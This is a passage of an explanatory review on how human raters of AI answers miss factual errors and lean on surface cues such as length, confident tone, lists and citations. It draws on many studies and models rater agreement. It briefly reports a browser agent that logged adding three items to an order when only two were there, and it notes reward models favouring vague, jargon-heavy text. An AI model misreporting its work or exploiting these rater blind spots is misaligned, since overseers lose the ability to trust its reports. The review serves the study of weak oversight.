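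However, workers in the 30-second condition also had to wait the full 30 seconds before moving on. Without a limit, about three quarters of judgments took less than 30 seconds, so the rule made most workers slow down. The improvement may have come from the extra time instead of the deadline.

A 15-second limit did not visibly lower kappa in a separate experiment that let workers finish sooner. Kappa was 0.49 for US workers, almost the same as without a limit, and 0.50 for workers in India, compared with 0.47 without one. But in another experiment, cutting the limit from 15 seconds to three lowered US workers' kappa from 0.52 to 0.39.

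Relevance can survive haste because the evidence for it is spread through the text. An article about carbon monoxide poisoning mentions the subject again and again, so a reader can recognise the topic from almost any part. A false date usually appears once. If a reader takes in a random share f of the sentences, and k sentences contain the evidence needed, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

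1 − (1 − f)^k.

A reader who takes in a random quarter of a text has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one of 20 sentences that reveal the topic, but only a 25% chance of seeing a single sentence that contains an error. Real skimmers favour beginnings, so they are more likely to see an error in the opening sentence and less likely to see one near the end. A rater who sees the error must still recognise it, which may mean looking outside the text, while a relevance judge has all the evidence on the page.

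Some relevance judgments also depend on details. Workers in the news-article study agreed least with the assessors on carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet damage to the eyes, two technical topics with strict criteria. Maddalena and colleagues suggest that time limits may suit general topics better than technical ones. But agreement on those two topics was poor under nearly every time limit they tried, so a few more seconds would not have been enough.

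## How many errors do raters miss, and do longer answers hide more of them?

In experiments where researchers knew where the errors were, people typically missed between a third and three quarters of them. The rate depends on the kind of error and how hard it is to check, and even specialists working in their own field miss many. Raters may miss more errors in longer answers, but this is less certain because none of these experiments put the same error into a short and a long version of one answer. The best indirect evidence comes from code review, where developers can overlook bugs near the end, and from estimates of how much a rater can check in a fixed time.

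### Wrong answers that programmers accepted

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found errors in 52% of the answers. That figure is out of date because current models are far better at programming, but the team also measured how well people spotted the errors.

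Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with answers people had written on Stack Overflow. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. This rate is for whole answers, not the individual errors in them.

The programmers had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. That left a little over four minutes per question to read it and two answers, check the answers and fill in the ratings. If the answers were typical in length for the study, reading them took about a minute and a half.

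The participants often missed errors that they could find only by running code or reading long documentation. Everyone tested code from at least one answer, but running code once doesn't always reveal a mistake. Only 2% of the code errors in the full set of 517 answers were syntax errors, which a computer flags immediately. Nearly half were logic errors, and code with faulty logic can run and still give the wrong result.

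Half the participants blamed their misses on a lack of expertise, and more than half on how thorough and insightful the answers seemed. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in the answers, but with 12 participants they could easily have missed a real link. The 39% miss rate is probably based on about 35 judgments, because participants rated 56 pairs of answers and ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. The rate could be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

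Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Someone choosing ChatGPT's answers at random would have picked a wrong one 62.5% of the time. Participants chose ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the difference is between 15 wrong answers and 12 or 13, which is too small to show that they liked wrong answers. But if they had been good at recognising errors, they would have chosen ChatGPT mostly when it was right, and there is no sign that they did.

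### Planted errors in short answers

When researchers plant errors in answers, they know exactly how many there are and where. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online to use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each person received three answers of about 200 words, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the answer gave a delivery time of two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the answer, and participants knew they should compare the two.

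When the chatbot answered straight away, people named the broken requirement in 38% of the flawed answers, a miss rate of 62%. When the researchers later explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it, they said yes for 50%. Some had probably noticed an error without writing it down, while others may have persuaded themselves afterwards that they had seen it. In 24% of the cases where people said they had noticed the error, they had still accepted the paragraph.

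Participants had enough time to read the answers. Reading 200 words takes 50 seconds at average speed, and participants spent 81 seconds reviewing each answer before they opened the questions about it. They then spent about as long on the questions, with the answer still visible. Four fifths of them said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that first asked two questions about their preferences. These people spent only 55 seconds reviewing each answer and named 30% of the broken requirements, compared with 38% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. They accepted 52% of flawed answers without changes, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so they seem to have become more willing to accept any answer, although they didn't report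 trusting the chatbot more.

False facts may be much harder to find than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues gave each person one answer that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its supporting source. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error. The researchers then dropped factual errors from the main experiment because they expected too few people to find them to allow any comparison.

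The pilot had only 21 people, too few for a precise rate, but it suggests that the 62% miss rate in the main experiment is for easier errors, which people could find without leaving the page. To find a false fact, they would have had to open a source, and even in the group that spent longer reviewing, people opened one for only 46% of answers. A false date in an ordinary chatbot answer is even harder to catch if the answer doesn't link to a source.

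Miss rates also need to be read alongside false alarm rates, since someone who flags every sentence will miss nothing. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested both by showing 50 people worked solutions in six formats, some correct and some with one planted error. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step solutions. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct solutions. All the solutions were short, usually about four steps, so the experiment did not test the effect of length.

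### Experts checking one sentence at a time

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists do much better, especially when they can't skip anything. The raters were PhD students who had published in the fields they were checking. Each student proposed six research questions, AI agents wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about judging. The student then judged about 40 sentences per report, each one separately.

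The researchers hid test sentences with known answers among the rest. Some were true, but most contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing important qualification. The students knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay. They correctly judged 60.8% of the test sentences.

That score combines two mistakes, accepting false sentences and rejecting true ones. Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 contained planted errors, and the students judged 87 sentences correctly and 56 incorrectly. They missed at least 33 of the errors (28%), if they rejected all 23 true sentences, and at most 56 (47%), if they accepted all 23. Marking every sentence as false would have scored 84%, so the students weren't suspicious enough of what they read.

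The students had to judge every sentence, so skimming can't fully explain these misses. The claims were also hard to check. In an earlier trial, a single difficult claim could take hours to check, and people worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report was even slightly outside their specialty. The students were highly confident in their verdicts, but a later round of work with AI checkers corrected many of those verdicts.

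A quick web search doesn't solve the problem either. SAFE, an automatic checker that splits an answer into single facts and searches Google for each, matched the final labels on 56% of the sentences in the *DeepFact* test set. *DeepFact*'s own checker, which looks for details inside the documents it finds, matched 83%. The comparison somewhat favours this second checker, because students had revised the labels after reading its arguments.

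Doctors did better in one small case described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An AI draft recorded a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Six physicians used the draft to write a discharge note, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. One error is too few to estimate a miss rate, but the case shows that people can catch a false statement in fluent text. Invented treatments may be easier to catch than a subtle misreading of a scientific paper.

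### Short, medium and long explanations

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test the effect of length. The researchers paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge ChatGPT's answers to 15 exercises adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a standard measure of critical thinking. One exercise asks whether an argument about free speech in modern democracies depends on an assumption about past democracies. ChatGPT analysed each problem step by step and ended with a yes or no. In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning unchanged.

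The explanations ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often participants judged the explanations correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of explanation | Rejected a wrong conclusion | Accepted a right conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
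| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People did worst with the short explanations, so longer explanations didn't steadily hide more errors. With short explanations, people accepted about 75% of the wrong conclusions and 72% of the right ones, which means they mostly agreed with ChatGPT and couldn't tell right conclusions from wrong ones.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may be a "sweet spot", detailed enough to engage people without overwhelming them, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals for wrong conclusions overlap. There could still be a real difference, but its size is very uncertain. There were also only seven flawed answers, about two or three per length group, so one unusually easy exercise could have produced the peak at medium length.

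Each exercise appeared at only one length, so differences in difficulty could easily be mistaken for an effect of length. The researchers modeled those differences, but had very few flawed exercises to estimate them from. They didn't model differences in skill between people, which may have made the intervals too narrow. A better test would show different people the same exercise at 50, 100 and 150 words, and the researchers propose something similar.

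Even 150 words take only 38 seconds to read. The errors were also unusual, because each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A false date in the middle of an 800-word answer usually contradicts nothing around it, so we can't tell from these results whether people would miss more false dates as answers grew longer.

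### Errors near the end

Code review resembles rating long answers in some ways, because a developer reads another programmer's changes looking for mistakes that aren't marked. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Without telling them, the researchers had planted one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped these two files for about half the participants.

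One of the bugs denied customers at membership level 2 a discount they should have received. Of the people who saw that file first, 61% found the bug, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. For the other bug, a command missing from the shipping cost calculation, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both bugs, the detection rate was 57% when the file came first and 40% when it came last.

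The participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. About three quarters of them thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. The effect might be larger among ordinary reviewers, because the researchers excluded people who finished in less than ten minutes without leaving a comment.

Fregnan and colleagues varied the position of the bugs but not the total amount of code, so they didn't test length directly. Position still matters for long answers, because a longer answer has more text after the point where attention starts to fade. The raters de Langis and colleagues tracked also skipped more words towards the end.

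Records of real code reviews point the same way, but they are harder to interpret. In projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, the same team found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for how much code had changed in each. Those files may have contained fewer problems. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier research that links larger changes to less effective reviews, but large changes are often more complicated, so size may not be the cause.

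Raters may also tire over a long session. In their first trial with research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people concentrated well on the first few claims but did worse as the work went on. They give no figures for this decline, but it influenced their main study, in which they asked the students to judge a sample of important and risky claims instead of every sentence in a report.

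In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for mistakes in an AI's written reasoning called it too long and repetitive, and some couldn't trace how it got from its premises to its conclusions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an AI agent that used a web browser and kept a wordy log of every step. Of the 31 completed attempts at set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read this and believed it, but the order contained only two.

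The length of the log may not have caused these failures. Participants were supervising three tasks at once, and at least one participant noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. The study also had no comparison group with a shorter log. The researchers later tested a redesigned display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Finding one error or finding them all

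A rater can miss most of the errors in an answer and still have a good chance of finding at least one. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, participants found 102 of the 212 bugs they could have found, or 48%. But 76 of the 106 people, or 72%, found at least one. The calculation is the same as for a skimmer's chance of seeing at least one relevant sentence. With a miss rate of m, and if finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of noticing at least one of k errors is

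1 − m^k.

With two bugs and a miss rate of 52%, the formula gives 73%, which almost exactly matches the observed figure. The researchers also checked whether people who found one bug were more likely to find the other, and saw no sign of it.

Longer answers usually contain more claims, and therefore more errors if the share of false claims stays the same. Suppose a rater has a 62% chance of missing each error, the miss rate in the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The rater then has a 38% chance of catching the only error in a short answer. In an answer four times as long with four errors, the rater has an 85% chance of catching at least one and so recognising that the answer is flawed, but misses about 2.5 errors on average.

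The 85% is too high if some raters never check anything. Suppose half the raters find no errors and the other half find 76% of them. The average miss rate is still 62%, but the chance that a randomly chosen rater catches at least one of four errors is only 50%. Adding more errors barely raises that chance, because the raters who don't check will miss those too.

Time limits also change the result. For example, a rater might have time to check five claims per answer, pick them at random and recognise every false one. If one answer has 20 claims, two of them false, and another has 60 claims, six of them false, the rater finds half an error on average in either answer. On average, the rater therefore misses 75% of the errors in the short answer and 92% in the long one. The chance of finding at least one error is similar, at 45% for the short answer and 42% for the long one.

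If the rater checks five claims in each of these two answers, they are about equally likely to find an error in either, even though the long answer has six false claims and the short one has two. A rater who judged only by the errors they found would therefore choose the long answer about as often as the short one.

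## What do raters judge by when they do not check the facts?

Raters who don't check the facts tend to judge by surface cues, preferring answers that sound confident, run longer, use lists or cite more sources. In experiments, confident wording and longer explanations made people more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it was right. The evidence on layout and citations comes mostly from chatbot users' votes and is harder to interpret, because an answer with more headings and sources may also be better.

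### What a factual error costs an answer

Factual errors lower an answer's score, but by less than some other faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected two sets of ratings for 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by four AI models. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

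The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting something in the user's request lowered them much less.

The first group may have forgiven the factual errors or not noticed them. The second group also gave each text an overall score after looking for errors, and those scores reflected the errors more closely. This suggests that raters overlook errors partly because they are not looking for them, although someone who has just reported an error may also feel obliged to lower the score.

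A bad overall impression can also make people report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and that this affects how they judge everything else about it. If so, raters may miss more false claims in an answer that makes a good first impression.

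Chatbot users also seem to give errors little weight. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed about 5,200 of these comparisons in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They used the AI model GPT-4-Turbo to describe each answer by 29 properties, such as friendliness, length and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then estimated how much each property affected people's votes when the other properties were equal.

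An answer with fewer severe errors than the other had a 63% chance of being chosen, where 50% would mean that errors made no difference. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the same answers, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%.

The comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, because it also judged what counted as an error. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its error labels and agreed with 85% of them. Wrong labels would pull the human figures towards 50%, so people may be somewhat more sensitive to errors than they appear here. The voters were also unpaid users with no duty to check anything.

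In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Raters can see bad grammar or a two-line answer at a glance, but they have to look up a date to know it is false. When the judges scored several qualities separately instead of giving a single verdict, AI judges became much better at penalising factual errors. Crowd workers did not improve significantly, perhaps because a separate accuracy score doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the error.

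### Confident wording

In the votes that Li and colleagues analysed, people clearly disliked answers in which a chatbot admitted its limits. Confident answers therefore win votes, and a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that confidence also makes errors harder to notice.

The researchers instructed five AI models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", in simple language, or in complex language. They also included answers written without a style instruction. Crowd workers then looked for errors in 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. Another group confirmed that the assertive answers sounded more assertive.

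The instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers themselves also checked 300 of the answers. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

| Style instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | The researchers found one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
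| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Compared with the researchers, workers reported factual errors about a fifth as often in answers written with no style instruction, more than half as often in cautious answers, and only about one eleventh as often in assertive ones. Workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate of the five groups, but the researchers found them among the least accurate. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to the workers.

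The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per style, and fewer once refusals are removed. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two answers, and the larger gap between styles is roughly 6 wrong cautious answers against 14 wrong assertive ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers could tell which tone an answer had, and they accept that their labels are not fully unbiased. But none of this explains why workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in answers with no style instruction, even though the researchers found at least as many in the assertive ones.

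The instructions asked these workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Most of them can't have looked up much, because in that time they also had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven kinds of error.

Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, because people may also see a good answer as more assertive.

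A chatbot can also state its confidence outright, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people AI answers to 40 questions each and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each phrase came with a long explanation, a short one or none, which made nine styles. The researchers rotated the styles so that each question appeared about equally often in all nine.

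Each step down in stated confidence lowered people's estimates for all three AI models in the experiment. People evidently understand these phrases and act on them. But the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" was not evidence that an answer was right.

A very positive tone seems to win votes as well. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to classify the tone of chatbots' replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The analysis can't rule out that the very positive replies were also better in other ways.

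### Length

The same experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is the clearest evidence that length makes an answer more convincing. People trusted answers with short explanations more than those with none, and trusted answers with long explanations the most. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

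The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that a person gave the right one a higher probability of being correct:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

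People who read a paragraph of reasoning were no better at spotting wrong answers than people who read a single sentence stating only a level of confidence. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences, where 1 means that the person always rated right answers above wrong ones and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The difference could be due to chance, and the data moderately favour there being no difference.

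The AI models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.75 for multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for short-answer questions. In a separate experiment, people shown the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUC of about 0.6.

Participants had little else to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose their own answers after seeing the AI's, and were right 51% of the time with one model and 45% with the other, almost the same as the models themselves. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. The researchers told people who judged short answers not to look anything up. The results therefore apply best to raters who don't know the subject and have no time to search. A specialist, or someone with time to look things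 up, might gain more from a longer explanation because it contains more to check.

Friedman and colleagues found no such steady effect of length, but Steyvers and colleagues' result is more reliable because they compared different lengths on the same questions.

Votes on real chatbot answers also favour length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns preference comparisons into scores for a reward model. LMSYS added style to the formula, so that the chance of answer A winning depends on which chatbots wrote the answers and on how the answers differ in style:

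P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + 0.249L + 0.031B + 0.024H + 0.019D)).

Here, s is the difference in strength between the two chatbots, and L, B, H and D are the differences between their answers in length, lists, headings and bold text. LMSYS divided each of the four style differences by the total for both answers, so that 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one, and then put all four on a common scale. If two chatbots are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, a one-unit difference on that scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. If the answers differ only in lists, a one-unit difference raises the chance for the answer with more lists to less than 51%.

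An effect of that size can change a ranking considerably. After LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

But a longer answer may be better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient includes both this advantage and any preference for length itself.

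The effect of length also depends on what people ask. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and found a length coefficient of 0.334. It was only 0.156 for questions that asked for a single fact, perhaps because extra words are less useful when someone wants a date or a name. The coefficient was 0.141 on *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature. Its team considers this a sign of less biased votes, though it could also mean that extra text is less useful in those answers. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default because style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

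### Padding, lists and jargon

To find out whether people like length itself, researchers have to add words without adding information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became nearly four times as long but made much the same point. For each feature, three people chose between the two versions of 100 answers, and the majority choice counted.

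Most of these changes did not make people prefer an answer. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12, so people mildly preferred answers with less of it. They did like lists, so their average reaction to the other four features was more negative than −0.12. A reward model's choices had a correlation of +0.36 with the same features. Reward models preferred the vaguer and more jargon-heavy versions much more often than people did.

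This can be reconciled with the votes for longer answers if people want more content but dislike padding. The raters also worked in conditions that encouraged care. In four of the five tests, they had passed a screening test for AI work, judged at most three pairs each and had to justify every choice in writing. They earned $1 for three or four minutes' work, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless answers. Someone rating a hundred long answers a day may not notice that a paragraph adds nothing.

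In ordinary preference data, raters choose formatted answers more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that many developers use to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Raters may seem to like lists partly because they like long answers, which tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, but it fell to 0.031 when LMSYS also controlled for length. In the rewritten answers, where the list was the main difference, people still preferred the version with the list most of the time. A list helps the reader by making an answer easier to skim, but it doesn't make the claims true.

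Some votes depend on an answer's position rather than its text. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats in which it had unexpectedly offered users a second answer. It found that these users favoured the answer on the left, and corrected its rankings for this.

### Citations

A citation shows raters where to check a claim, so it should be more useful than a list or a confident tone, but only to raters who open the source. For the others, a row of links is one more thing that makes the answer look well researched.

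Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, they then used an AI model to compare each cited web page with the claim it was meant to support. Citations to irrelevant pages were associated with almost as many extra votes (0.273) as citations that supported the claim (0.285). Most voters apparently either didn't open the links or didn't mind when the pages were irrelevant.

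The researchers stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant links may also have been longer or more comprehensive. Still, if voters had routinely checked the sources, irrelevant citations should have lost an answer votes, or at least gained it far fewer.

On *SciArena*, however, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed the *SciArena* votes together with another set of research questions, ResearchQA. In both, people preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall, so citing the same paper repeatedly did not help.

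In the ResearchQA data, people also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A mismatch can be a sign that the AI model invented a source, so marking the answer down is sensible. But raters can spot a mismatch just by comparing two parts of the page, and that check wouldn't catch an answer that cites a real paper for something the paper doesn't say.

### Why more looks better

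Steyvers and colleagues link their result on length to an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in which students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. The arguments were either strong or weak. When the exam would not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When students expected to take the exam, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three weak ones.

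Students with something at stake thought about what the arguments said, and the others seem to have noticed mainly how many there were. Raters are often closer to the second group. They didn't ask the question, won't use the answer and may earn nothing extra for careful reading. An answer with nine reasons then looks better supported than an answer with three, even if several of the nine are false. (Arena's voters did ask their own questions and still favoured longer answers, so low involvement can't be the whole explanation.)

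People also judge quality by apparent effort. Kruger and colleagues (2004) told some readers that a poem had taken four hours to write and others that it had taken 18. Those who believed it had taken longer thought it was better. In a later experiment with pictures of medieval armour, the effect was stronger when a blurry image made the quality harder to judge. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct may likewise be impressed by the work that seems to have gone into it. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues often blamed their missed errors on how thorough the answers seemed.

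Judging a report by its length and organisation makes some sense when a person wrote it, because long, well-organised reports usually take time to produce. A chatbot can write 2,000 words with headings and a reference list in under a minute, so the length of its answer is weak evidence of how carefully anything in it was checked.

### When a cue is good evidence

A rater who relies on surface cues isn't necessarily making a mistake. If right answers have a cue more often than wrong ones, a rater with no time to check does better by using it than by guessing. How much better depends on a ratio:

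odds of being right, given the cue = odds without the cue × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue).

Suppose half of all answers are right, and that 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones sound confident. A confident answer is then twice as likely to be right as wrong, which gives it a 67% chance of being right. If 80% of wrong answers also sound confident, that chance is 50%, the same as for any other answer. A rater who still trusts confident answers more is then relying on a trait that is unrelated to accuracy.

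Steyvers and colleagues showed that wording can become a useful cue. They looked only at judgments where the wording happened to match the AI model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' ordinary explanations. People still didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because knowing that the AI is probably wrong isn't enough to identify the right answer. But a rater who only has to choose between two existing answers could benefit directly.

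An experiment that changes a cue and measures whether ratings change can show that people use the cue, but not that they are wrong to use it. A sensible rater who has learned that confident answers are usually right will also trust a wrong answer that a researcher has rewritten to sound confident. To find out whether raters rely on a cue too much, researchers need ordinary answers with gold labels. They can then compare how well the cue predicts which answers are right with how strongly it affects raters' choices. If raters give the cue more weight than it deserves, they would choose more accurately by relying on it less.

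Assertive tone was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Suppose a rater compares an assertive answer with a cautious one, and exactly one of them contains a factual error. If the researchers' error rates are right and errors in the two answers are independent, the assertive answer contains the error about 70% of the time, so a rater who always trusted it would do worse than chance. This is a rough estimate from about 20 wrong answers, though. The models were also instructed to be assertive or cautious, and tone may be a better guide without such instructions.

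Researchers could also test whether raters rely less on cues such as tone and length when they can check the facts. Half the raters would get a source for each claim and enough time to read it, and the other half would get only the answers. If the raters with sources relied much less on these cues, that would suggest that the others used them because they could not check the claims. If both groups relied on them equally, the cues would be distorting raters' judgment even when they could check. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

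Length may be a better guide to completeness than to accuracy. A longer answer about applying for a visa is more likely to mention the photograph, the fee and the processing time, so length is reasonable evidence that nothing important is missing. But each additional claim could be wrong, so length is poor evidence that the answer is free of errors. A rater who gives one overall verdict can easily treat length as evidence of both completeness and accuracy.

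## Do raters agree less as answers get longer?

Raters probably agree less about factual errors as answers get longer. The most direct test would measure how often people agree on ordinary preference comparisons at different answer lengths, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from short factual answers and stories, where the longer texts were usually also harder or of a different kind. High agreement doesn't always mean the ratings are accurate, because raters who each check a small part of a long answer can all miss the same error.

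### Two raters with time for five checks

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all answers contain one false claim among n claims, and the other half contain none. Two raters each check k claims, chosen independently at random. They recognise a false claim whenever they check it, never flag a true one, and mark an answer as flawed if they find the error. Each rater's chance of finding the error in a flawed answer is d = k/n.

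The raters always agree on the answers without errors. They disagree about a flawed answer when exactly one of them finds the error, which has a probability of 2d(1 − d). Since half the answers are flawed,

observed agreement = 1 − d(1 − d).

Each rater marks a share d/2 of all answers as flawed. If they handed out the same number of verdicts at random, they would agree with probability

chance agreement = (d/2)² + (1 − d/2)² = 1 − d + d²/2.

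In the formula for kappa, the top of the fraction is then d²/2 and the bottom is d − d²/2, so

kappa = d / (2 − d).

The table shows the results for raters who have time for five checks.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of finding the error | Correct verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 25% | 63% | 81% | 0.14 |
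| 40 | 12.5% | 56% | 89% | 0.07 |

As answers get longer, kappa falls steadily, but raw agreement drops to 75% and then climbs back to 89%. With 40 claims, both raters miss the error in 77% of the flawed answers and so agree that those answers are fine. Raters are right less often on 40-claim answers than on 10-claim answers, but a developer who looked only at raw agreement would conclude that they were more reliable on the longer ones.

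Kappa falls much less if the number of errors grows with length. Suppose one in every five claims in a flawed answer is false. A flawed answer with 40 claims then has eight errors, and a rater who checks five claims has a 69% chance of finding at least one. Kappa is 0.53 instead of 0.07. Beyond 40 claims, extra length hardly matters, because the chance of finding an error in five checks depends almost entirely on the share of claims that are false. That share may rise with length, which would make errors easier to find. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that AI models add more speculative details as their answers get longer, mainly because they run out of learned facts.

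But if every claim carries some risk of being false, long answers are also more likely to contain at least one error. If a share p of answers is flawed, the formula becomes

kappa = d(1 − p) / (1 − pd).

When 90% of long answers are flawed and each rater has a 69% chance of noticing a flaw in one, kappa is below 0.2. Nearly all the answers should be flagged, so whether a rater flags one depends mostly on which claims they happened to check.

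The model also assumes that raters check different claims. If both always checked the first five, they would agree every time and kappa would be 1 at any length, even though they would miss seven out of eight errors in a 40-claim answer. Real raters probably check some of the same claims, since the people de Langis and colleagues tracked mostly skipped the ends of answers.

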